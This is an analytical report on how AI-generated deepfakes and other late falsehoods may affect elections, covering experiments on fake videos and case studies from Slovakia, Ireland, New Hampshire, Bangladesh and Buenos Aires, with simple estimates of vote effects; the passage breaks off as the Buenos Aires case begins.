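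How far a fake departs from a politician's known character also matters. In an experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries, a plausible fake of a prominent Democrat was more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones damaged the politician's standing more. In Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, 601 viewers explained their reactions to three fakes in their own words. Those who distrusted the plausible fake mostly doubted the politician's sincerity rather than the recording's authenticity.

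Voters have no settled view of an unknown candidate's character, so they could not dismiss a fake as something she would never say, and they may be more likely to believe it. But the fake would also shock them less, because it would not contradict their expectations of her. The experiments do not show which effect would matter more.

Warning viewers that a video is fake may not remove its effect either. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* used deepfakes made for the study, one political and one not, so that no participant could have seen them before. The videos still influenced people's judgments even when a warning identified them as fake.

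### Experiments closer to a low-information race

Two experiments tested synthetic media about subjects participants had no earlier impressions of. Utah Valley University published one of them, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, in June 2026. Amacher, Banner and colleagues asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional housing assistance measure, showed each of them one of four videos (real or AI-generated, for or against the measure), and then asked again. The speaker in the videos was not a candidate.

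Amacher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much real and AI-generated videos changed opinions, and they conclude that deepfakes influenced potential voters "just as effectively as real media". The report does not describe a control group that watched no video, so readers cannot tell how much either kind changed opinions.

Another problem is that the researchers recorded only the size of each person's change in support, not its direction. If one person moves a point toward "yes" and another a point toward "no", the average change in support is zero, but the average size of the change is one point. People often answer the same question slightly differently the second time, so some of the recorded change could be noise. The study was also too small to rule out modest differences. With about 316 people watching each type of video, it would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting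 a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

Its results on detection are more informative. Only 16.4 percent of those who saw an AI-generated video identified it as one, while 58.7 percent thought it was real. Across both types of video, 56.5 percent of answers were "real", so if the groups were the same size, about 54 percent of those who saw a genuine video called it real, slightly fewer than for the fakes. Viewers therefore did no better than guessing when they did not know the speaker. Viewers of the Pelosi and Buma fakes were far more suspicious, but those fakes were older, had visible flaws and contained outlandish statements, so familiarity with the speakers is not the only possible reason.

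In the other experiment, 1,904 Americans saw a mock social media feed with images of a fictitious politician. Some saw sexually explicit deepfakes, and others saw private or neutral images. The explicit deepfakes lowered ratings of the politician's trustworthiness, competence and leadership, and made people less willing to vote for the politician. This shows that synthetic media can hurt a candidate voters know almost nothing about. But the experiment didn't include a famous politician for comparison, and sexual images may work differently from a false statement or a fake confession.

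Nobody seems to have published an experiment that keeps the fake the same and varies only how well known the candidate is. The 2025 review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* found 13 studies of what makes people more or less susceptible to deepfakes, seven of them on the viewer's cognitive ability or something related to it.

Researchers could test this directly by inventing a candidate, randomly giving participants 2, 10 or 20 facts about the candidate, and showing everyone the same fake. If each fact counted as much as the fake, the updating rule predicts that opinions would move 33, 9 and 5 percent of the way toward what the fake suggests. Telling half the participants the candidate's party would show how much of the protection comes from the party label.

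### Scarce attention and hard persuasion

Simon and Altay use research on campaigns to argue that fears about AI and elections are exaggerated. They stress that voters' attention is hard to get and that messages rarely change the minds of people who do see them. One experiment removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. It found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. Another delivered an eight-month advertising campaign to 2 million persuadable voters and found only small effects on turnout.

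Simon and Altay cite evidence that people usually adjust their beliefs in the direction of new information, but only slightly and seldom for long. The updating rule predicts small adjustments when n is large, as it is for presidential candidates. Simon and Altay's main evidence comes from national politics, so it supports a conclusion about well-known races better than one about a county commission race.

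They doubt that AI content would outperform other material in low-information settings. If they are right, AI may not add to the danger, but obscure races are not necessarily safe. A council race that a deepfake could swing is vulnerable to deepfakes, even if a false leaflet could swing it just as easily.

Trust in a video's source may matter more than the video's quality. Simon and Altay argue that a poor-quality video from the BBC would have far more impact than a high-quality one from an ordinary social media user, because people trust the BBC to check it. They also say that floods of false content are a bigger worry when people are unsure whom to trust. Voters in a town without a newspaper may have no trusted source on the candidates. That doesn't make an anonymous video more credible, but the video faces less competition from more trustworthy sources.

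### From advertisements to deepfakes

The claim that deepfakes would have more effect in obscure races is an inference from studies of ads, mailings and conversations. The basic reasoning should also apply to deepfakes, but the sizes of the effects may differ.

A fake could sway voters more than an ad. Kalla and Broockman think campaigns fail to persuade people partly because, by election day, they have already heard most of what campaigns tell them. An invented scandal is new to everyone. It can also be much worse than anything an honest opponent could say, so the impression it gives is further from the voter's existing opinion.

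A fake could also have less effect than an advertising campaign. The advertising estimates describe the effect of 100 extra broadcasts, while a fake might appear only once, online, to people who live elsewhere. Viewers may not believe it, and a campaign that openly runs one may alienate voters.

The ratio between offices is a safer guide than the absolute numbers. Suppose a fake changed a presidential candidate's vote share by 0.05 points. If deepfakes followed the same pattern as television ads, a fake that reached the same share of voters in a state treasurer's race might change the result by up to about 1 point. The effect could be larger in a non-partisan council race, but no advertising study of this kind covers one. Reaching the same share of voters would also be harder without the television coverage and online sharing that a presidential fake can attract.

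## Fakes released in the last days, as in Slovakia in 2023

People have long worried about fakes that appear just before an election, when there is little time to answer them. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) collects warnings from the time, including one from 2019 in which Matt Price of the security company ZeroFox asked what would happen if a deepfake went viral "two or three days before an election". Something close to this happened in Slovakia in 2023, when a forged recording of a party leader appeared two days before the parliamentary election of September 30, which his party lost. The polls and the size of the known audience make it unlikely that the recording changed the result, though some commentators called it the first election that a deepfake had swung.

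### The forged conversation

The main contenders were Smer, a populist party led by the former prime minister Robert Fico, and Progressive Slovakia, a liberal party led by Michal Šimečka. Fico promised to end military aid to Ukraine, while Šimečka wanted to keep the country's pro-Western course.

The fake, a video lasting 2 minutes and 13 seconds, showed still photographs of Šimečka and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N, while cloned voices discussed buying votes in Roma communities and how Tódová would receive a payment. The creator had added subtitles because the sound was poor. Another fake, released a few days earlier, portrayed Šimečka as planning to double the price of beer.

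The International Press Institute (IPI) and the German newspaper taz reconstructed the events of September 28. The table combines their timeline with details from *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023).

| Time on September 28 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 a.m. | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 12:05 p.m. | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwards it to his Telegram channel |
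| About 3:05 p.m. | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
| About 3:20 p.m. | A Facebook user sends Tódová a link |
| 3:45 p.m. | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP start to examine it |
| 3:58 p.m. | Denník N announces that it is a hoax |
| 4:41 p.m. | Police warn the public about manipulated recordings |
| 9:51 p.m. | AFP publishes its analysis |

Nobody has publicly identified the video's creator. Harabin had forwarded it from a hidden account called "Gabika Ha", and it has not been traced any further. Earlier on the morning of Harabin's post, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to secure a victory for Progressive Slovakia through bribery and blackmail. Daniel Milo, who ran the interior ministry's center for countering hybrid threats, suspected Russia but could not prove that the statement and the video were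 connected. Prosecutors refused to open a case in January 2024, but according to an update to Women Press Freedom's *Slovakia* (2023), they were investigating by March, when Tódová testified.

Estimates of the clip's audience vary. Robert Barca, the AFP fact-checker who examined it, counted more than 100,000 views on Facebook, about half of them through Marček's posts, and another 30,000 on Instagram. Harabin's Telegram post had about 13,000. Tomáš Kriššák of Gerulata Technologies, which tracks disinformation, told The Times that hundreds of thousands of people had heard it (*Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?*, 2023). The higher figure is possible because the clip also spread through chain emails and private groups, where nobody could count the listeners.

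### Denials during the silence period

A *silence period* is a legal ban on campaigning, and sometimes on election coverage, just before a vote. Slovak law ends the campaign 48 hours before election day (Národná rada Slovenskej republiky, 2014), so the ban began at 00:00 on September 28, about 12 hours before Harabin's post.

The ban made the official warnings less useful. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) reports that authorities could say only that the recording concerned the chairman of a party in the election. The police warned people about AI-generated recordings without saying which ones. Denník N and AFP still published their findings, and Šimečka called the recording a "colossal, blatant stupidity".

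*Correction lag* is the time between a fake's appearance and a credible denial reaching the people who saw it. Denník N published its denial 53 minutes after Marček's Facebook post and almost four hours after Harabin's Telegram post, with more than a day and a half left before the polls opened. AFP's fuller analysis came nearly seven hours after the Facebook post. Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, told IPI, "The damage is done within a few hours; the reaction takes days," which is bleaker than this timeline suggests.

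These times are minimums, however, because the fake's audience may not see or trust a published denial, and for some listeners the correction lag may never have ended. Tódová told The Times that her friends and readers recognized the fake, but that people who voted for Smer or the far-right party Republika thought it was real. Those voters were unlikely to believe her newspaper. A statement from Fico might have convinced more of them, but he said nothing about the clip.

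The Dial reports that TikTok was the first platform to act and that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had begun blocking posts by late evening. Facebook labeled Marček's post as false that day, but Kőváry Sólymos found it still online in November. According to Women Press Freedom, Meta's rules on manipulated media at the time covered video but not audio. Milo's center later called the platforms' response to its election reports "slow, ineffective and, above all, inadequate", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Slovakian centre for combating hybrid threats regrets ineffectiveness of measures*.

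A silence period mainly restrains people who are willing to follow the rules. GLOBSEC's *Guidelines for Social Media Platforms and Search Engines to Safeguard Elections* describes a Slovak party that ran a deepfake of President Zuzana Čaputová as a paid advertisement, even during a silence period. Before the 2023 vote, ODIHR (2023), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, noted that the authorities usually reviewed campaign complaints only after an election. The threat of a penalty might deter a party, but a review after the vote would come too late to stop a fake from reaching voters.

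Silence periods can also limit a late attack. In May 2017 hackers released thousands of stolen emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, mixed with forgeries, shortly before France's pre-election blackout. The election authority asked the media not to publish the material, most outlets held back, and Macron won easily. That restraint worked because voters depended on newspapers and broadcasters to explain a huge collection of documents, whereas they can understand a two-minute recording on Facebook without a journalist's help.

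### Did the recording decide the election?

Most of the final polls before the recording appeared had Smer ahead. Much of the case that the recording affected the result rests on Šimečka's apparent lead in the polls, but that lead was in the exit polls, which ask people how they have just voted. The table gives the last poll from each of seven firms, the exit polls reported by The Slovak Spectator, and the result.

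| Poll | Dates | Smer | Progressive Slovakia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polis Slovakia | September 16–20 | 24.4% | 15.1% |
| NMS | September 21–24 | 19.4% | 19.7% |
| SANEP | September 17–25 | 22.6% | 16.1% |
| Ipsos | September 22–25 | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| AKO | September 20–26 | 17.7% | 18.0% |
| Focus | September 22–26 | 18.0% | 16.6% |
| Median | September 25–26 | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Median exit poll | September 30 | 19.1% | 20.0% |
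| Focus exit poll | September 30 | 21.9% | 23.5% |
| Result | September 30 | 22.9% | 18.0% |

Before the fake was released, the seven firms' polls averaged 20.4 percent for Smer and 17.8 percent for Progressive Slovakia. Progressive Slovakia received almost exactly the share the polls had predicted, and Smer did moderately better than expected. Focus's report on its final poll, *Volebné preferencie politických strán* (2023), gave 95 percent confidence intervals of 15.3 to 20.8 percent for Smer and 14.0 to 19.3 percent for Progressive Slovakia. Smer's result was about two points above the top of its range, while Progressive Slovakia's was well within its range.

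The gap between the exit polls and the result can't be evidence of the recording's effect, because anyone whose vote it changed had already voted when they spoke to an exit pollster. If the fake had moved many people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, the exit polls should have shown Smer doing better, not worse.

A more likely reason for the gap is that some Smer voters refused to talk to pollsters. *Polls by Focus, Ako, NMS and Ipsos were relatively accurare* (Dohnal, 2023) summarizes an analysis by the daily newspaper Sme that gave this explanation and found the exit polls much less accurate than the final polls. Median's figures are consistent with this explanation. The firm's last poll before the recording underestimated Smer's result by about 3 points, and its exit poll underestimated it by almost 4. Voters avoiding pollsters could explain both errors, while votes changed by the recording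 could explain only the first, because the exit poll asked people how they had actually voted.

The size of the audience also makes a decisive effect unlikely. Smer won 147,881 more votes than Progressive Slovakia. Each voter who switches between the two changes the gap by two votes, so the recording could explain Smer's first place only if it made about 74,000 people switch. The recorded views on Facebook, Instagram and Harabin's Telegram channel come to about 143,000. Even if each view was a different voter, more than half of them would have had to switch. If 300,000 people heard the recording, one in four would have had to. Ordinary campaigning in American general elections has an average effect close to zero, and even the chatbots that changed opinions in Canada and Poland did so over a whole conversation.

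First place did not automatically decide who would govern, though. Smer formed a coalition with Hlas and the Slovak National Party, and the three parties together had won 79 of the 150 seats. The Slovak National Party received 5.6 percent of the vote, only about 19,000 votes above the 5 percent threshold for seats. The recording could have affected whether it won seats by shifting far fewer votes than were needed to change who came first. But nothing suggests a late surge, because the seven final polls had put the party at 5.7 percent on average.

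Progressive Slovakia did not blame the recording for its defeat. Tomáš Valášek, its vice-president, told The Times that the party's analysis suggested it had done better than its rivals among undecided voters in the final days. His account is more credible because a losing party has a reason to blame a forgery, although it also has a reason to defend its campaign. Ipsos, NMS and Median had all recorded rising support for the party in September. Their final figures were 1 to 2 points above the party's actual result, so a small late loss remains possible.

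Others think the fake could have affected turnout. Veronika Hincová Frankovská of the fact-checking organization Demagog SK told The Times that the recordings might have mobilized people who already opposed Progressive Slovakia. Turnout did rise, by 2.7 points to 68.5 percent, but the high stakes and many other things could have brought people to the polls. The silence period banned new opinion polls after September 27, which also made such effects harder to detect.

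The Dial's subheading said that a digitally altered video had "swung" the election, although the article itself says that nobody can definitively measure the video's influence. The recording could have changed a few thousand votes, but the evidence gives no good reason to think that it changed who formed the government.

### Why the recording found believers

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that attention to AI hid more important reasons for Fico's victory. Many Slovaks felt close to Russia, were tired of the war in Ukraine, or had lost faith in a chaotic government that fell in December 2022. Only 18 percent trusted the government before the election. More than half believed false stories about election manipulation, and Smer and Republika had made the possibility of fraud a campaign theme.

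Many people already suspected that liberals would rig the election, and the recording seemed to confirm it. That would have helped people believe the recording, but may also have limited its effect on votes, since those who held this suspicion were probably not planning to vote for Šimečka.

De Nadal and Jančárik also stress that politicians helped to spread the fake. The danger in Slovakia was that politicians could present a fake as genuine and claim to believe it. This is the reverse of the *liar's dividend*, the benefit a politician gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Marček wrote that he had no doubt about the recording and that the police would soon come for Šimečka. Marček's and Harabin's posts account for about 63,000 of the 143,000 recorded views.

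De Nadal and Jančárik warn that research showing a small audience for false stories may miss what people share in private groups on Telegram and WhatsApp, and that much of this research comes from countries where people trust the news more than Slovaks do. This is a fair objection to treating 143,000 views as the whole audience, but it isn't evidence that people in those groups changed their votes.

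### Late but not obscure

Slovakia's 2023 election was a high-salience contest, although it is often used as a warning about elections in general. NDI's *Slovakia's September 2023 Election* describes unusually high stakes and exceptional international attention. Voters had strong party cues because the parties were well known and the ballot was a choice between party lists in a single nationwide constituency.

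The fake had little time to influence voters, and it drew a quick response because people across the country were following the election. Within hours, a national newspaper, an international news agency, the police, a ministry and the media regulator had all reacted. A fake released just as late in an obscure mayoral race might not have drawn such a response.

Many voters were undecided late in the campaign, but estimates vary widely. The Dial reports that 30 percent were undecided a week before the recording appeared, while NDI's research in July put the figure at 22 percent. In the final Focus poll, which gave people a list of parties, only 3.2 percent of respondents planned to vote but had not chosen a party. The Focus figure probably understates how many voters were still persuadable, because people who name a party when asked may still be open to changing their minds. The Dial's figure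 may include people who never voted.

### How quickly persuasion fades

Political messages lose much of their effect within days even when nobody corrects them, so a fake that people hear just before voting has less time to fade.

The clearest evidence comes from a field experiment in Texas. In early 2006 Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let the political scientist Alan Gerber and three colleagues randomize when its television ads started in each area and how many ran. The researchers interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. They reported in 2011 that heavy advertising raised Perry's support by roughly 5 points in the week it aired, but that the effect had largely disappeared a week or two later.

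In a 2013 study, Seth Hill and three colleagues compared the effects of advertising in the 2000 presidential election and in lower-level races in 2006. Most of the effect faded quickly in both, but some of it lasted at least six weeks in the presidential race. Ads had a larger immediate effect in the lower-level races, but that effect faded faster and more completely. One explanation is that people who follow a presidential race use each message to update a lasting opinion, even if they forget the message itself. In a race they hardly think about, they may rely on whatever they remember when they vote.

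If fakes work in the same way, timing matters most in less prominent races. On the day people see it, a fake about a candidate for state treasurer might do more damage than one about a presidential candidate, but a month later the damage might be smaller.

In the experiments with fakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, most of the drop in the politicians' ratings had faded by the end of the week, which suggests that a shocking fake is no harder to forget than an ad. But those participants saw the fake once, as part of a study. A real scandal can come up again in the news and in conversation, which would renew its effect.

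### The cost of waiting

A fake released in the last days has less time to spread, and it can't sway people who have already voted. Slovak voters could vote by post only from abroad, so almost everyone voted on September 30. In many American states, a large share of ballots arrive before election day.

Suppose that 40 percent of votes are cast early, on average two weeks before election day. One fake appears three weeks before election day, when nobody has voted, and has time to reach 40 percent of voters. Another appears two days before, when only 60 percent of the votes are still to come, and reaches 20 percent of the remaining voters. Either fake initially changes the choice of 5 percent of the people it reaches. The share of these changes that survives until a person votes is

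share remaining = (1/2)^(days until the person votes ÷ half-life)

The half-life is the time it takes for half of the effect to disappear, whether people forget the fake or learn that it is false. For the late fake, with a half-life of seven days, the share of all votes that change is

0.60 × 0.20 × 0.05 × (1/2)^(2/7) = 0.49 percent

For the early fake, early voters vote 7 days after its release and everyone else votes 21 days after it. That gives

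0.40 × 0.05 × (0.40 × 1/2 + 0.60 × 1/8) = 0.55 percent

| Half-life of the effect | Fake released three weeks before | Fake released two days before |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.55% of votes | 0.49% of votes |
| 2 days | 0.07% of votes | 0.30% of votes |

If the effect fades slowly, the early fake changes slightly more votes because it reaches more people. If the effect fades quickly, the late fake changes about four times as many votes as the early one. The numbers are invented, but together with Hill and colleagues' results they suggest that the last days are more dangerous in lower-level races than in presidential ones, if a fake can reach voters quickly enough.

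The example assumes that early voters are as persuadable as everyone else, but people who vote early have usually made up their minds. Suppose that 10 voters in every 100 are open to persuasion and that only one of those 10 votes early. A fake released after 40 percent of the votes are in then misses only 10 percent of the voters it could have persuaded. Early voting still protects the ballots already cast, but it offers less protection than the share of votes cast early suggests.

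The best time to release a fake also depends on what it claims. A false claim that a candidate has withdrawn, such as the one released on the eve of the Buenos Aires city election in 2025, only has to be believed until people vote. A complicated allegation of corruption may have to be released earlier, so that people have time to hear about it and discuss it.

### A false tweet in Ireland in 2011

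A false message may have had a larger effect on Ireland's 2011 presidential election than the Slovak recording had in 2023. Seán Gallagher, a businessman known from the television show *Dragons' Den*, was running as an independent. In a Red C poll published on October 23, four days before the vote, he had 40 percent and Michael D. Higgins of the Labour Party had 26 percent.

The last televised debate took place the next evening on the national broadcaster, RTÉ. Martin McGuinness, the Sinn Féin candidate, accused Gallagher of collecting a €5,000 check from a businessman for Fianna Fáil, which had become deeply unpopular during the financial crisis. Gallagher disputed the story. The presenter, Pat Kenny, then read out a tweet saying that the man who had given Gallagher the check would appear at a press conference the next day. Kenny attributed the tweet to McGuinness's campaign, but the campaign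 did not run the account that posted it. Gallagher then answered much less firmly and said the man might have handed over an envelope, which drew laughter from the audience.

McGuinness's campaign disowned the tweet while the program was still on air, but RTÉ did not tell viewers. The correction was therefore delayed even though the denial came almost immediately. Ireland's broadcasting regulator upheld Gallagher's complaint of unfairness in 2012, and RTÉ apologized and paid damages in 2017.

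| Candidate | Red C poll published October 23 | First-preference votes on October 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Seán Gallagher | 40% | 28.5% |
| Michael D. Higgins | 26% | 39.6% |

Gallagher's support fell by 11.5 points, far more than sampling error would explain. In a Red C survey after the election, more than a quarter of voters said they had changed their minds in the final week, and Gallagher lost the most from these changes. This is good evidence that the last days of the campaign mattered, but it doesn't separate the effect of the tweet from the effects of McGuinness's accusation, Gallagher's answers, other questions about his business dealings or the coverage that followed. The 11.5 points are best read as a rough upper limit on the tweet's own effect.

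The case shows what a late falsehood can do without AI or even an altered image. Unlike the Slovak recording, the tweet had a trusted presenter who read it to a national audience as if it were genuine. Gallagher also had to respond live, and a candidate's bad answer is real evidence that remains after the falsehood is corrected. He had no party label and was running for a largely ceremonial office, so his personal reputation counted for a lot. Šimečka's supporters, by contrast, could vote for a party and its foreign policy, whatever they thought of the recording on Facebook.

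## False withdrawals and false voting instructions, as in Ireland in 2025

A *false withdrawal* is a fake claiming that a candidate has left the race. It can lose the candidate votes without changing anyone's opinion of them, whereas the Slovak recording could lose a party votes only by making people think worse of its leader. Supporters may stay at home or choose somebody else because voting for someone who has quit seems pointless. False voting instructions, such as a wrong polling date or a claim that the election has been cancelled, can also stop people from voting as they intended.

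### How these fakes differ from smears

A false withdrawal can have a turnout effect or a persuasion effect. A deceived supporter who stays home changes the margin by one vote, while one who switches to the main rival changes it by two. Even a supporter who switches still prefers the original candidate.

The number of votes a candidate loses to a false withdrawal is

votes lost = supporters reached × share who still believe it when they vote × share who act on it

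Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fake reaches 1,000 of a candidate's supporters. If it is a smear and 2 percent of them change their vote, the candidate loses 20 votes. If it is a false withdrawal that 30 percent believe until they vote, and two-thirds of those people act on it, the candidate loses 200. A false withdrawal can lose the candidate more votes because it doesn't have to turn supporters against the candidate, only convince them that voting for the candidate is useless.

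The party cue therefore offers less protection. A committed Democrat has a partisan reason to dismiss a story that a Democratic candidate took bribes, but not a story that the candidate left the race because of poor health. Loyalty can even make a fake more effective if it shows a trusted party leader telling supporters what to do.

However, a denial should work better against a false withdrawal. A politician who denies taking a bribe may be lying, but one who says "I am still running" can hardly be wrong, and the election authority can confirm it. In the experiments with fakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, a fact-check did not restore people's opinions of the politicians, but a false withdrawal may not damage those opinions in the first place. If a denial cuts the share of believers in the example from 30 percent to 3 percent, the loss falls from 200 votes to 20.

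A claim that the whole election has been cancelled may keep both sides' supporters at home. If 300 of one candidate's supporters and 250 of the other's believe it and don't vote, turnout falls by 550 but the margin changes by only 50.

### The imitation news bulletin

Ireland elected a president on October 24, 2025. Only two candidates were still campaigning: Catherine Connolly, an independent supported by several left-wing parties, and Heather Humphreys of Fine Gael, a party in the governing coalition. On October 21, accounts named "RTÉ News AI" published a video that imitated a bulletin from the national broadcaster. According to RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake*, the video circulated while Connolly took part in the final television debate, but *EDMO Ireland comments on AI-generated election disinformation* (Culloty, 2025) places its appearance after the debate.

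According to The Irish Times, the bulletin showed a fake version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announcing that Connolly had withdrawn. A fake Connolly then confirmed it "with great regret", and someone in a fake crowd called out "No, Catherine." A fake of RTÉ's political correspondent, Paul Cunningham, said that Friday's election was cancelled and that Humphreys would become president automatically. Supporters of either candidate who believed the election was cancelled had no reason to vote.

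A real withdrawal had made the story more plausible. Jim Gavin, the candidate of Fianna Fáil, another governing party, had ended his campaign on October 5, so voters knew a candidate could drop out late. He had withdrawn too late to have his name taken off the ballot, so seeing Connolly's name at the polling station would not prove to a voter that she was still running. But Gavin's withdrawal had not cancelled the election, which should have made the last part of the bulletin harder to believe.

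Aidan O'Brien, a researcher at EDMO's Irish branch, told RTÉ that the video was far better than any other deepfake he had seen in the campaign. It mixed genuine footage with AI-generated material, copied RTÉ's graphics and studio, and pronounced Irish names correctly, which suggested to him that its creator knew Irish politics well. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* noted unnatural mouth movements and a voice that didn't seem to come from anyone in the picture.

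Barry Scannell, a member of the government's AI advisory council, found the video so convincing that he looked for the story on RTÉ's website and other news sites. When he went back to the Facebook page, he saw that the video was AI-generated. The Journal reported that the page was called "NOT The Real RTE News!", but people who saw the clip in their feeds may never have opened the page.

The same accounts had published other fake bulletins. RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* describes one announcing that 56 percent of ballots were spoiled and another in which the chair of the National Women's Council seemed to say that Connolly belonged in a nursing home. Nobody has established who made the videos or why.

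### How quickly people responded

The withdrawal video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and received almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares, according to The Irish Times. The Journal reported 160,000 views for that video alone, but this figure probably covers the whole series, because Irish Independent headlines collected in the OECD's *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* give it for "videos" in the plural. Neither figure includes copies on X.

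Ireland's Electoral Commission learned of the video on Tuesday evening and immediately asked the platforms to review it, through channels they had agreed on beforehand. Its chief executive, Art O'Leary, later told a parliamentary committee that "we caught it within minutes of it appearing online", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. Most of the 12 hours therefore seem to have passed after the Commission found the video.

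Meta removed the Facebook account for impersonation on Wednesday, after the Irish Independent had also contacted the company. YouTube closed the corresponding channel. X left copies online and said it would label them as manipulated media. The Electoral Commission (Coimisiún Toghcháin) could only request removals, because the government had not yet brought into force the part of a 2022 law that would let the commission order them. The Irish Examiner attributed the delay to concerns raised by the European Commission. The Electoral Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) confirms that it still had no formal powers over online disinformation.

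Connolly denied on Wednesday that she had withdrawn, saying, "I am absolutely still a candidate for President of Ireland." She also filed a complaint with the Commission. Her denial came at least 31 hours before the polls opened at 7 a.m. on Friday, and national news outlets repeated it.

Platforms did not always give less prominent fakes this much attention. O'Brien and Culloty (2026) report in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* that EDMO's Irish branch flagged 26 pieces of AI-generated election content. YouTube acted on eight of nine and TikTok on five of ten, but Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn acted on none of their combined seven. Seven is a small number, and much of the material was crude. *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and a partner organization, found 43 election posts with AI-generated media, only 14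 percent of which carried a label. The withdrawal video had an AI label on YouTube but none on Facebook.

### What the Irish result can show

Connolly won easily, so the fake did not change the winner, but it could still have cost her some votes. An Irish Times poll published the week before the video appeared put her on 38 percent, Humphreys on 20 and Gavin on 5, with most of the rest undecided or not planning to choose a candidate. The table recalculates those figures for people who named a candidate, so they can be compared with the result.

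| Candidate | Poll before the fake | First-preference votes |
|---|---|---|
| Catherine Connolly | 60% | 63% |
| Heather Humphreys | 32% | 29% |
| Jim Gavin (withdrawn) | 8% | 7% |

Connolly did slightly better than the poll suggested, so her support did not collapse. A small loss is still possible, because the poll had a margin of error of a few points and many people were undecided.

Gavin received 103,568 votes even though his withdrawal was real and had been national news for almost three weeks. Some people had probably missed the news, and others may have voted for him in protest. Since a candidate can keep some votes after a real withdrawal, a candidate should not lose the vote of everyone who believes a false one.

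Turnout was 45.8 percent according to International IDEA's *Presidential Election, 24 October 2025*, up 1.9 points from 2018. The fake bulletin reached too few people to visibly affect this figure. About 3.6 million people were eligible to vote, so even if each of the 30,000 views came from a different voter, only 0.8 percent of the electorate saw it. If a tenth of those people had believed it and stayed at home, turnout would have fallen by less than 0.1 points.

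Voters also spoiled a record 213,738 ballots, or 12.9 percent of those cast. A campaign urging people to spoil their votes is a much more likely cause than Connolly's supporters thinking she had quit. In an official survey, 45 percent of those who had spoiled their ballots said they disliked all the candidates, and 27 percent objected to how candidates were selected.

Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026) describes this survey, which interviewed the same 1,312 people early in the campaign, during election week and just after the vote. The five most common reasons for not voting included being away from home and not knowing whom to vote for. None was a belief that a candidate had quit or that the election had been cancelled. But respondents chose from a list, which may not have offered such an answer. With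 an audience of 30,000, the video would have reached only about 11 people in a sample of this size.

### A cloned president in New Hampshire

On Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democrats in the state received calls in a clone of Joe Biden's voice. The message urged them to save their vote for November and ended, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." In fact, people who vote in a primary can also vote in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of a former state party chair who was helping to run a campaign for Biden.

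This fake was meant to lower turnout and relied on party loyalty, since Democrats who liked Biden had the most reason to follow his supposed advice. The primary was also unusually confusing. The national party had refused to recognize it because of its date, and Biden was not on the ballot, so supporters had to write in his name. People who knew about the dispute might well have believed he wanted them to stay at home.

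The state attorney general's office estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. It publicly said the message was false on Monday, the day before the vote, and the story quickly became national news.

About 124,000 people voted in the Democratic primary. New Hampshire's secretary of state had predicted 88,000, and about 61,000 had voted in 2012, the last time a Democratic president was seeking re-election. The calls may still have lowered turnout slightly, and publicity about the fake may have led some people to vote. Biden won with about 64 percent and finished roughly 55,000 votes ahead of Dean Phillips, a margin more than twice the highest estimate of the number of calls.

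Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, had done paid work for Phillips's campaign, which condemned the calls. Kramer claimed he had acted alone, to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, and a telephone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. But in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every charge of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The defense had argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party did not recognize it, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. The verdict does not show which argument, if any, persuaded the jury.

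### Two independents in Bangladesh

On January 7, 2024, the day of Bangladesh's parliamentary election, videos on Facebook seemed to show two independent candidates announcing that they had withdrawn, Abdullah Nahid Nigar in the Gaibandha-1 constituency and Beauty Begum in Bogura-2. Bangladeshi fact-checkers identified the videos as deepfakes.

Real withdrawals had again made such claims plausible. The main opposition party was boycotting the election, and the governing Awami League had withdrawn its candidates from both seats to help an ally, the Jatiya Party. Candidates elsewhere had also quit during the campaign. As independents, Nigar and Begum also had no party label to protect them.

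Nigar won anyway, while Begum lost to the Jatiya Party's Shariful Islam Jinnah. Neither result shows whether the fake videos cost the candidates votes. There is no reliable count of how many people in either constituency saw the videos, and no polling from before and after they appeared. Constituencies had about 400,000 registered voters on average, but these two contests each received far less outside attention than the Irish presidential election.

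### A false instruction from a party leader in Buenos Aires

Buenos Aires elected half of its 60-member city legislature on May 18, 2025. PRO, former president Mauricio Macri's party, had governed the city since 2007 and ran a list of candidates led by Silvia Lospennato. It competed for conservative voters with President Javier Milei's party, La Libertad Avanza, whose list was led by Milei's spokesman, Manuel Adorni.

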